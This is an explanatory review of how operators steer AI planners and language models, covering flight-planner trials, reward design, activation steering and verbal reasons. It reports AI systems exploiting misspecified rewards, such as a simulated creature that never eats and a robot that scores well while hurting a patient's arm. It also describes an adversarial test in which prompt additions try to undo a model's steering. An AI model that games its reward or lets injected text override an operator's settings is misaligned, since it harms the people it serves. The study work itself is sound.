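In the trial of NASA's flight planner, Brandt and colleagues tested four airline dispatchers and two pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each worked through two 50-minute sessions with about six diversions in each. The planner recommended airports in both sessions. In one, the operator also had the table of factors, adjustable weights and an electronic checklist. In the other, the operator had a paper checklist and could not see or change the weights. Because the sessions differed in several ways, the results can't be attributed to the sliders alone.

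All six preferred the full package, with an average rating of 8.5 on a scale where 9 was the strongest preference. They rated the weights 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in choosing an airport. Their answers after each session were less clear-cut. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2017) separately reported how the same six people behaved, including where they looked. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the package had no effect. Researchers usually want it below .05.

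| Measure | With the package | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the airports they chose (out of 9) | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Confidence in the planner's recommendations | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Planner's recommendations were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Seconds per change of flight plan | 101.2 | 63.7 | .026 |
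| Of these, seconds looking at the planner | 53.6 | 27.5 | .009 |
| Of these, seconds looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 | .06 |

On average, the operators' confidence in the planner rose almost as much as their confidence in their own choices, but the six differed too much for the planner result to be significant. One participant said the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted."

Operators reported a lower workload with the package but took more than half a minute longer to change each flight plan. They looked at the planner for much of the extra time. Moving the sliders explains only part of this, because operators who didn't move them still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 without the package. Reading the table presumably took up some of the rest. Strybel and colleagues did not measure how good the diversions were, and they end by asking whether the extra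 time improved them.

The operators also seem to have looked less at the flight instruments, charts and maps, which Strybel and colleagues treat as a possible sign of how much people checked the planner's advice. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance. If it is real, the package made people more confident in their decisions while they checked them less against other sources. Checking less would be sensible if the table already contained what they needed, but a problem if the table was wrong.

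Strybel and colleagues also counted how many of the six operators moved the sliders in each situation. Five changed the weight of distance when there was a fire in the lavatory. Two changed weights because of bad weather at the destination, one because of a fire in the wheel well, and one during the medical emergency. Because five of the six corrected the same preset, it is probably wrong for lavatory fires, and the designers could fix it so that later dispatchers don't have to.

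In a later trial by Battiste and colleagues, 12 airline pilots flew three short scenarios in a simulated cockpit with the tools and three without. The pilots' ratings of their awareness, workload and trust did not differ between the two conditions. They still preferred to have the tools, and they asked for better labels on the sliders. Shively (2017) summarized the ground-station work for a NATO group in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* and reported only "potential advantages and disadvantages" of the approach.

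### Experts who tuned by trial and error

Inexperience may explain these results, since the MIT volunteers learned their system in about 45 minutes. People who set weights for a living might do better. Researchers who train AI systems set weights when they write reward functions, but most of them work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 study of learning systems for cars, looked at eight projects whose researchers had described their process. All eight had started from a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or factors until the car drove satisfactorily.

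Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in the field change the weights for an hour each. The task was a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature became thirsty at random and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The goal was for it to spend as many of the game's 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Each participant chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and set four numbers: the reward for a step spent hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

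Sixteen of the 30 experts submitted rewards that did not describe the task, because for at least some positions of the food and water, the best way to earn those rewards was not the best way to avoid hunger. One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The expert set these rewards at 1, −1, 0.3 and −0.35 respectively. This is a reasonable ranking of individual moments, but the learning system adds up rewards over the whole game. A creature that stands by the water and keeps drinking can collect 0.3 on nearly every step, so its best strategy is never to go and eat.

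Most of the experts (83 per cent) judged how good each state was in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. They could have avoided this problem by giving a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97 per cent of the experts wrote a more elaborate one.

Trying out the rewards did not reliably expose the mistakes. The food and water moved to new corners each time an expert trained a new creature. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 were right when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were right when they were in opposite corners. An expert who got neighbouring corners could see the creature eat and drink as intended and conclude that the reward was correct.

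Experts also rejected good settings. Booth and colleagues used three standard learning algorithms to retest every reward tried by 22 people who had each tried several and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had rejected a reward that did far better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, and the chosen one gave about 1,000. The expert's chosen reward suited one combination of algorithm and settings but failed with another.

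The mistake about accumulation does not apply to a dispatcher, whose planner scores a single list of airports once. The problem with testing still applies, because a dispatcher who adjusts the weights until the right airport comes first has checked them against only one emergency, and they may be wrong for the next.

Language models have since taken over much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, then revises it based on how a simulated robot trained on it behaves. Each further revision helps less, probably because the model mostly adjusts the weights and leaves the function's structure alone.

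Of 67 behaviours that humanoid robots learned, nine scored above 75 per cent on the benchmark's measure, but two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The judgement of two raters who helped write the paper is weak evidence, but hardly anyone would dispute that the force on the arm was unacceptable. Automatic tuning means people don't have to choose the numbers, but someone still has to notice when a high score comes from the wrong behaviour. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) examines one proposed aid, a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences.

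### Controls that do nothing

If people like controls that don't improve their results, they might also like controls that have no effect. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested this with settings for a social media feed. Users can't easily tell whether such a setting works, because they don't know what the feed would have contained otherwise. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

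The placebo effect of control settings may be weaker than it first appeared. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), whose team included Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which people who chose their own lottery ticket rarely felt more likely to win. Dummy controls seem to please some people some of the time, but there is no good reason to think that operators in general can't tell a working control from one that does nothing.

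Even a small effect matters for the drone and flight trials, because neither included a group with dummy controls. The MIT operators with checkboxes may have felt confident because they had told the planner what they wanted, or because having checkboxes is reassuring. A fourth group with dummy checkboxes would have helped separate these explanations. Operators who blame themselves for a control that doesn't work are also unlikely to report it.

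### A small amount of control

A control can still improve results indirectly, by persuading people to use a good algorithm they would otherwise reject. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether letting people correct the algorithm would change this.

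In the first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real school students to predict how the student had ranked in a maths test. They could get help from a statistical model, and the experimenters told everyone that its predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. One group had to choose between their own predictions and the model's, unchanged. A second group had the same choice but could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 points, and a third could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions. A fourth group saw the model's predictions and could use them however they liked. Everyone earned more for more accurate predictions.

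People chose the model considerably more often when they could adjust it, and they made better predictions as a result. In a second study, how much they could adjust the model made little difference to how many people chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not particularly care about having more. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and more inclined to believe that it predicted better than they did. After everyone had received feedback, people with a tight limit on their adjustments predicted more accurately than people without one. This fits earlier research, in which human adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

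The obvious lesson for designers is to provide a slider with a short range. Operators would accept the planner more readily and couldn't do much damage to its plans. Such a slider might even have helped the participants in the study by Forest and colleagues score better on value and time.

But the people predicting test results had the same nine facts about each student as the model and no others, so most of their corrections could only add error. The dispatcher has just heard over the radio that the passenger has stopped breathing, which is information the planner lacks. A limit on adjustments that keeps a poorly informed person from spoiling a good recommendation would also keep this dispatcher from changing the weight on arrival time enough to send the aircraft to Denver.

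## Sliders for neural networks and language models

A dispatcher who wants to change the weight on arrival time can find it, because an engineer wrote it into a formula. If a neural network trained on thousands of past diversions did the planner's job instead, its recommendation would come from millions of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Flight time would affect the result through many parameters at once, and probably none would represent flight time alone, so a slider would have nothing obvious to adjust.

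Engineers have found ways to add sliders anyway, mostly for language models. They can train a network on several reward functions and let the user choose the mixture, train it to produce output that matches scores given in its input, or shift its internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs.

### Mixing reward functions

A developer who wants a chatbot's answers to be both thorough and brief can score each quality with its own reward function and train the chatbot on a weighted sum of the rewards, as Selder and colleagues did with their simulated arms. These weights are as easy to read as a planner's, but a user who wants a different mixture must wait for another training run.

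*Rewarded soups* (2023) offered a shortcut. The developer trains one copy of the model on each reward function and then averages the copies, parameter by parameter:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Here θ₁ is all the parameters of the copy trained on the first reward, and λ₁ is that copy's share of the mixture. The shares add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.2 in the thorough copy and 0.6 in the brief one, setting the slider three-quarters of the way towards thoroughness makes it 0.3. The user can move the slider after training, and two training runs are enough for every position between the two copies.

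It is a little surprising that this works, because a network's output is not proportional to its parameters, and the average of two good networks could easily be a bad one. *Rewarded soups* nevertheless reports that the method yields Pareto-optimal models (called efficient above) on several large tasks. But an efficient model may not be the one the user asked for. Averaging two copies equally may not give the same model as training on an equal mix of their rewards, so the slider's numbers are only a rough guide to the trade-off. The slider also covers only the qualities that the developer thought to reward.

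### Scores in the input

SteerLM, another method from 2023, gives the model its settings as part of the text it reads. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the method, developers first train one model on human ratings to predict attributes of an answer, such as how helpful it is. That model then labels a large collection of questions and answers. Finally, the developers train a second model on the labelled collection, with each answer's scores included in the input. The result is a model that samples its answer y from

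Q(y | a, x)

where x is the user's question and a is the list of requested scores. In *HelpSteer*, the scores run from 0 to 4 and the labelling model predicts nine attributes. A slider for humour would simply change one number in a.

The model responds to the number because, in training, answers with a high humour score tended to be funny. This procedure doesn't check whether a new answer deserves the score the user requested. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges this gap and describes a second version of SteerLM intended to close it. In that version, the model generates several answers to each question, and further training moves it towards the answers that better match the requested scores. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, which means that a reference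 model would assign its text a low probability. That version used different data and training steps, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

Scores in the input also sit alongside everything else the model reads, and later text can counteract them. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a language model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate input for control. From the start of training, each passage came with a list of features it contained and features it lacked, drawn from a vocabulary of 844. The part of the network that writes the answer can read this list but cannot change it.

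To test the separation, Castillo and colleagues steered several models towards 50 concepts and had another AI system write additions to the user's request meant to remove each concept from the answer. Mancelle-3B kept 92 per cent of its original concept score, while two stronger models steered by ordinary prompts kept 26 and 19 per cent. The fairest comparison is with Pythia, an older model of similar size, which the researchers trained further on the same steered conversations. Pythia kept 85 per cent when steered by a written instruction and 73 per cent when steered by a SteerLM-style list of scores. Training on steered conversations may therefore account for much of the gain over ordinary prompts on this attack.

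The separate channel made a clearer difference against an attacker trained for the task. This attacker removed 21 of 47 concepts from Pythia with written instructions and 11 of 33 from Pythia with scores, but only 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B. For an operator, this robustness could matter more than fine adjustment. For example, if a dispatcher decides to put medical care first, a message from the airline about fuel prices should not override that decision. Mancelle-3B is still a weak model. It scores 35 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 57 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models steered by prompts, though Qwen was trained on more than 20 times as much text.

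Commercial language models come with much coarser settings. Many let the user or developer choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and some have a separate verbosity setting for the length of the answer. A developer could build either one as SteerLM does, by putting a label in the input. Both settings control quantities. If the dispatcher asked such a model where to land, more reasoning effort might lead it to compare more airports or to notice that one has no ambulance, but the reasoning setting has no position that means "minutes matter more than kilometres". Lower verbosity would shorten the explanation, which could make it harder for the dispatcher to see which priorities the model applied.

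### Pushing the activations

The remaining method leaves the parameters and the input alone. A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the token's *activations*. A developer who wants a slider for flattery collects the activations for flattering text and for other text, averages each group and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of it:

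h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's activations at one layer, h′ is what the model uses instead, and α is the coefficient set by the slider. A coefficient of zero changes nothing, and a negative one pushes the model away from flattery. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) points out that this range suits people's preferences, which can be strong, weak or opposed to one another's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes similar directions for character traits, called *persona vectors*. Software can extract one from just a written description of the trait, and a developer can then use a negative coefficient to suppress a trait that later training introduced by accident.

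The formula resembles a planner's, but α works differently from a planner's weight because activation steering doesn't score or compare options. α sets how strongly the model is pushed along the direction, and operators can learn how much flattery results only by reading the output. The direction may also capture any other differences between the two groups of text.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured such side effects in a variant called *feature steering*. Software finds many directions, or features, and an automated process labels each one according to the text in which it is active. Turning up one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied the coefficient from −20 to 20 for 29 features related to social bias and politics. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as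 usual on tests of general knowledge. Beyond that range its accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

Even within the usable range, a feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. Turning "gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 raised the model's scores for gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent, so a user who turned it up to reduce bias would have made both worse. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature for immigration itself increased them by only 3.9 per cent. Anthropic explains that a label describes the text in which a feature is active, which may not match the effect of turning it up. Some features worked well, such as "multiple perspectives and balance", which reduced age bias by 17 per cent when set to 5, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. But the researchers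 tested only 29 features out of millions, using multiple-choice questions.

Such a slider also behaves differently from a planner's at high settings. If a dispatcher raises the weight on flight time in a weighted sum and keeps the other weights in proportion, the planner never switches to a slower airport. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the trait grows stronger with the coefficient up to a point and then weakens. The response also varied by type of behaviour. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to text steered towards six emotions. They perceived five of the six more strongly as the coefficient rose, but past about 0.15 (on that study's own scale) the text typically became harder to understand.

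A designer can limit the slider to strengths that keep the text coherent. But the right limit varies with the emotion, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says that in practice people still choose the strength by ad hoc tuning. So each control needs its own tests before an operator can trust its whole range.

### Steering compared with prompting

This work would be worthwhile if steering controlled a model better than a written instruction does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts, using two small models from Google's Gemma family with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, based on whether it contained the concept, addressed the user's request and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is zero if any of them is zero.

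Prompting easily outperformed steering, even though Wu and colleagues had tuned the slider for each concept by trying 14 strengths on some of the requests and using the best one on the rest. A direction made by subtracting averages did much worse than prompting, and automatically discovered features did worse still. With every steering method, greater strength made answers less relevant to the request.

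Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They found that with better selection and labelling, discovered features score close to LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that was also in the comparison. This is a large improvement for the features, but LoRA scored well below prompting.

A stronger challenge comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who asked what a prompt does to a model's activations. They found that it changes them a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual formula pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the token:

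h′ = h + αλ(h)v

The user still sets α, but a small learned function, λ, calculates from each token's own activations how much of the push that token should get. Heyman and Vandeputte trained λ and v to reproduce the changes that successful prompts had made. The best version did this at every layer of the model and overtook prompting on the same benchmark:

| Method | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion parameters |
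|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token steering (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Discovered features | 0.151 | 0.191 |

On the smaller model, the gain came with noticeably less relevant answers. One benchmark tested persona vectors for three bad traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). A simple difference between averages gave trait scores of 29 to 35 on three models when the text was as coherent as prompted text. Prompting scored 72 to 96, and token-by-token steering scored 84 to 96.

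Steering also beat prompting on every test of social bias in *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues. Steering directions tuned on one test improved results on that test by 12.8 per cent, but by 8.3 per cent and 1 per cent on two tests they were not tuned on.

The new method is in effect a copy of a prompt with a strength control added. It can do whatever the prompt could do, but only for one concept at a time, and each concept needs its own training. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested instructions about format, with mixed results. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting produced the right format 86 per cent of the time and the best steering method 72 per cent. One reason is that some of these instructions contain a number. A single direction cannot distinguish "write three sections" from "write two sections", though a prompt can easily state either.

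Combining prompts and steering gave the best results on format. Across four models, prompts alone succeeded 62 to 86 per cent of the time, while prompts combined with one form of token-by-token steering succeeded 83 to 93 per cent of the time, with some loss of coherence. It is uncertain whether this advantage extends to larger models, because all four are small and prompting improved much more than token-by-token steering between the smaller Gemma and the larger one. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell the use of a model over the internet do not normally give their customers.

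### When people moved the controls

In most of these comparisons, software chose the coefficient and a language model graded the result, but an operator has to do both. *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with no special training could learn to direct a controller whose inner workings they couldn't see. The controller, which was learned, moved an on-screen cart left and right to keep a pole balanced upright, and the players had to get the cart past a series of gates, as in a slalom.

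The players controlled the cart only indirectly, by moving and resizing two circles, one on each side, that attracted it. At each step the software multiplied the controller's score for each move by the circles' score for it and made the move with the highest product, except for a share of moves that it chose at random. Nobody told the players what the circles did, and the effect was partly backwards. A larger circle on the right pulled the cart to the right, which tipped the pole to the left, and the controller then drove the cart left to catch the pole.

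Boulard and colleagues recruited 22 pairs. One player had the circles and the other could see the gates, so they had to talk. After 30 minutes, 14 pairs had reached what the researchers call a good level. Those 14 seem to include six pairs who averaged between one and three gates in a row, although even the easiest level had four gates. Another eight averaged more than three, and the best pair averaged 11. The circles overrode the controller in only 4 to 18 per cent of steps. Pairs who overrode it more often did no better, and the best pair overrode it in fewer than 5 per cent of steps.

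These people learned to use a control whose workings they never saw, and 15 of the 22 players who knew that an AI was driving the cart said they forgot about it. But the game was easy to learn from, because the cart responded at once, everyone could see when the pole fell, and players could try again after a failure. A dispatcher who diverts a flight gets no second attempt, and may never learn whether another airport would have been better. A language model's reply is easy to read, but a side effect such as more age bias may not show in any single answer.

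Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, gave people sliders for a language model's writing style. For each writing task, their software generates 30 drafts, finds up to three directions along which the drafts' activations vary most, and has a second language model name them. A request for an urgent message to colleagues produced sliders for urgency, formality and directness. When the user moves several at once, the software adds the directions together:

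h′ = h + ‖h‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

The factor ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activations, so that a setting gives a push in proportion to what is already there.

Sixteen people with experience of writing prompts revised the same five drafts with the sliders and with written instructions. They spent 3.2 minutes on each draft with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with instructions. Their median rating for mental demand was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 5 with instructions. They rated their own success equally high with both methods, but nobody else judged the texts, so it isn't clear which method produced better writing.

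The sliders seem to have helped people who did not know what to ask for. All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have thought to request those changes in a prompt. One participant wanted to make a storm more uncomfortable to read about but could not describe the idea. The software offered a slider for "dissonance", which the participant liked. Sliders can therefore help an operator who has a priority but cannot state it, but only if the software happens to offer the right one. Five participants added a slider of their own.

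Participants were less sure that each slider changed only the quality it was labeled with. Their median rating on that question was 4.5, close to neutral. Thirteen of the 16 used a display that marked the differences between drafts. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts, and they split evenly over which they would use for their own writing. One who preferred prompts wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want." Participants had been told to rely on the sliders in the slider condition, and several asked for a way to use both.

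## How an AI system uses a reason given in words

A stated reason can let an AI system handle cases its operator never mentioned. Suppose NASA's planner recommended Denver and the dispatcher could answer it in words. "Not Denver" would remove one airport from the list. If the dispatcher added "because the runway is icy", the reason would also count against every other airport with an icy runway, and it would stop counting against Denver when the ice melted.

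### What a reason adds to an order

Many rules could explain one correction. A system given the correction "not Denver" might infer that the dispatcher wants to avoid Denver itself, icy runways or crowded airports. A reason eliminates most of these rules. The table uses invented conditions to show how three versions of the correction would affect four airports.

| Airport | Runway | Traffic | "Not Denver" | "… because the runway is icy" | "… because it is crowded" |
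|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Icy | Heavy | Out | Out | Out |
| Pueblo | Icy | Light | In | Out | In |
| Salt Lake City | Clear | Heavy | In | In | Out |
| Casper | Clear | Light | In | In | In |

Now suppose the dispatcher is worried about ice but mentions the traffic. The planner drops Salt Lake City, which would have been fine, and keeps Pueblo, which has the same ice as Denver. When the traffic clears, it puts Denver back on the list even though the ice is still there. Given the order without a reason, the planner would have kept Salt Lake City and left Denver off. A system applies a wrong reason as widely as a right one, and people can give wrong reasons in good faith.

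Even a correct reason doesn't specify how strongly it should apply. If every runway within range is icy, the dispatcher might want the aircraft to fly on or to land on the least icy one. The planner has to infer whether "because the runway is icy" is a constraint, which rules out icy runways, or a weight, which only counts against them.

An AI system also needs to distinguish reasons that supply a fact from reasons that express a value. If an operator tells a drone scheduler, "Not that vehicle, it's under repair," the scheduler was missing a fact. It should treat the vehicle as unavailable until the repair is finished and leave all its weights unchanged. If the operator says, "Not that vehicle, I would rather finish late than lose it," the scheduler may already have had all the facts. It needs to change how it trades time against risk, probably for other vehicles too. A scheduler that mistook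 the repair for a preference might keep avoiding the vehicle long after it was fixed. Facts are easier to check, since a maintenance log can confirm the repair, but only the operator or a commander can confirm how much a late finish matters.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out the mathematics of this with a game about picking mushrooms. The reward for picking mushroom a is

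R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

where φ(a) lists the mushroom's features as ones and zeros (blue or not, spotted or not) and w lists what each feature is worth. This is the planner's weighted sum again. A missing fact is an error in φ, and a missing value is an error in w.

In the game, an *instruction* tells the listener which mushroom to pick. A *description* gives the worth of one feature, such as −2 for blue, and the listener rules out every set of weights that disagrees with it:

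P(w | description) ∝ P(w) if the description is true of w, and 0 otherwise

There are six features, and a description can give any of five values. If each feature could take any of those values, there would be 15,625 possible sets of weights, and a single description would narrow them to 3,125.

An instruction can still be the better choice when the speaker can see the mushrooms in question. Sumers and colleagues score an utterance by how much it helps over H choices, of which the speaker can see only the first:

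U = (1/H) × (reward now) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in later cases)

If H is 1, only the present choice counts, and instructions give the highest possible average reward. As H grows, descriptions do better because they still apply when the listener meets different mushrooms. By this reasoning, a dispatcher who will check the next diversion can just say "not Denver", but one who is about to leave the planner in charge of 30 flights should explain why.

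People seem to understand this without being taught. In an experiment, 99 participants advised tourists who would visit one mushroom patch that the participants could see and up to three that they could not. Of the participants, 96 used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting only the visible patch and descriptions for the rest. They had to choose one or the other from a menu each time, so the experiment doesn't show what an instruction and its reason achieve together.

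An order can also hint at its reason. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers the weights that would have made the advice the most helpful thing to say. It averaged 0.94 per choice on later patches, versus 0.79 for a listener that took the words literally, and most of the gain came from instructions. This inference depends on a correct view of what the speaker was trying to do. Listeners that assumed the same H for every speaker did worse than one that inferred H from the advice.

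### A reason in the prompt

The simplest way to give a language model a reason is to put it in the *prompt*, the text the model reads before it answers. The reason then affects the answer like any other text in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) classify uses of language by how long their effects last. Feedback in a prompt affects one episode, while feedback used in training affects every later one.

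A reason like "there is ice on the runway" only needs to last a short time. Some systems save an operator's remarks and reuse them in later sessions, so someone has to delete the ones that no longer apply. Tayal and colleagues warn that low-quality saved memories spread mistakes and that outdated ones can mislead.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, measured how much reasons in a prompt help. They tested four language models on six standard sets of questions. Before each question, the model read six solved examples, either with or without an explanation of each answer. The last column of the table shows the results when the models got no examples and were only told to reason step by step. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

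| Test | Examples only | With human explanations | With GPT-4o-mini's explanations | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | – | 90.0 | 80.6 |
| Judging causes | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 64.8 |
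| School mathematics | 72.4 | – | 76.8 | 80.9 |

Human explanations made almost no difference on one test and lowered accuracy on the other. A model's explanations helped a great deal on the sarcasm and logic tests. But the models also did much better on both of those tests when they reasoned step by step without seeing any explanations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from prompting the model to reason before it answers, rather than from what the explanations say.

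The content of an explanation matters to some extent. When Dhaini and colleagues attached GPT-4o-mini's explanations to the wrong examples from the same test, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on average than with correctly matched explanations. On the logic test, it fell from 92.6 to about 74.5 per cent, which is still above the 67.1 per cent for examples without explanations, although those examples were different.

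These explanations justified answers that a model could often have worked out anyway. An operator's reason may contain something the model can't otherwise know, such as the state of a runway, and could then help much more. The four models are also small or old by current standards.

### Turning words into a reward function

A system that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, and an operator's words can help supply one. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a network to judge whether a game-playing agent's actions matched an instruction. The agent earned small extra rewards when they did, and it learned faster in games where ordinary rewards were rare. But the network had information only about the agent's past actions, not the scene around it, so it could not have used a remark such as "avoid the skulls" or a warning about an icy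 runway.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, let a large language model, GPT-3, act as the reward function. Training works like this:

1. The user describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples of it, with or without an explanation.
2. The agent plays a round of the game, and software turns the outcome into text.
3. GPT-3 reads the user's words and the outcome, and answers whether the outcome is what the user wanted.
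4. Software converts "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to 0. The agent learns from this reward and plays again.

In one experiment, the agent played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, both get nothing. The agent had to learn when a particular user would reject an offer, for example whenever it was below 30 per cent of the total.

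Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten examples without explanations, and it judged new offers about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on the same ten. With only one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 was roughly as accurate as it had been with ten, while the classifier, which could not use the explanation, got worse. When they removed the explanation from the single example, GPT-3's accuracy fell by 31.67 per cent on average and the trained agent's by 28.8 per cent.

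A single example can fit several different preferences. Suppose the only example is a user rejecting an offer of $5 out of $50. The user might reject anything below 30 per cent, below 60 per cent, below $10 or below $100, all of which are preferences that Kwon and colleagues tested. An explanation can show which kind of threshold the user has in mind.

This method is hard for an operator to check because GPT-3 returns a verdict on each outcome, but no list of factors and weights that anyone could inspect or correct. In later systems, as with the humanoid robots described earlier, a language model writes the reward function itself as computer code. Tayal and colleagues describe Eureka, from 2024, and two successors from 2025, CARD and PROF. CARD revises the code using recorded behaviour and doesn't need to retrain the agent for every revision. PROF extends the approach to agents that learn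 from existing data.

Translating a reason into code makes the weights visible again. "Because the runway is icy" could become a weighted penalty for ice, and the operator could adjust the weight with a slider. Someone still has to compare the code with the sentence because, as Tayal and colleagues point out, the code must reflect what the user meant as well as run. For example, a program that penalises all cold airports would run, but it would not match the reason the operator gave.

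### Reasons attached to training examples

Developers can also attach reasons to the examples a system learns from. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) did this with film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. A person highlighted the passages, usually seven or eight, that supported the verdict of each training review. The software learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones by giving a weight to each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks.

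For each highlighted passage, the software made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. The classifier should be less sure of its verdict on the copy, because some of the evidence has gone. For a favourable review, Zaidan and colleagues expressed this as

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where x is the original review, v is the copy, w is the list of word weights and μ is the required difference in confidence. For an unfavourable review the signs are reversed. The software may break this rule, but it pays a penalty each time. Many sets of weights give the right verdict on every training review, and the rule favours those that do so because of the highlighted words.

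With the largest training set, highlighting raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent, removing about a third of the errors. But three of the four people Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long when they had to highlight passages as well as give a verdict, and the fourth took more than four times as long. In that time, they could have labelled at least twice as many reviews without highlighting. Zaidan and colleagues hypothesise that highlighting is the better use of time in some situations.

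A highlighted passage shows where the evidence is but not how it supports the verdict. One annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" to support a favourable verdict, and another highlighted part of the same passage to support an unfavourable one. Presumably the first was thinking of how the movie comes together and the second of its flaws, which written reasons would have made clear.

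Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark what should not affect the answer. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits in images with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, so the network could get the answer from the shade alone. In the test images, the shade was random. The network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test, compared with 96 per cent on a test of the same digits without squares. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because a network using the square already gave the right answers in training.

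To discourage this, Ross and colleagues added a term to the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

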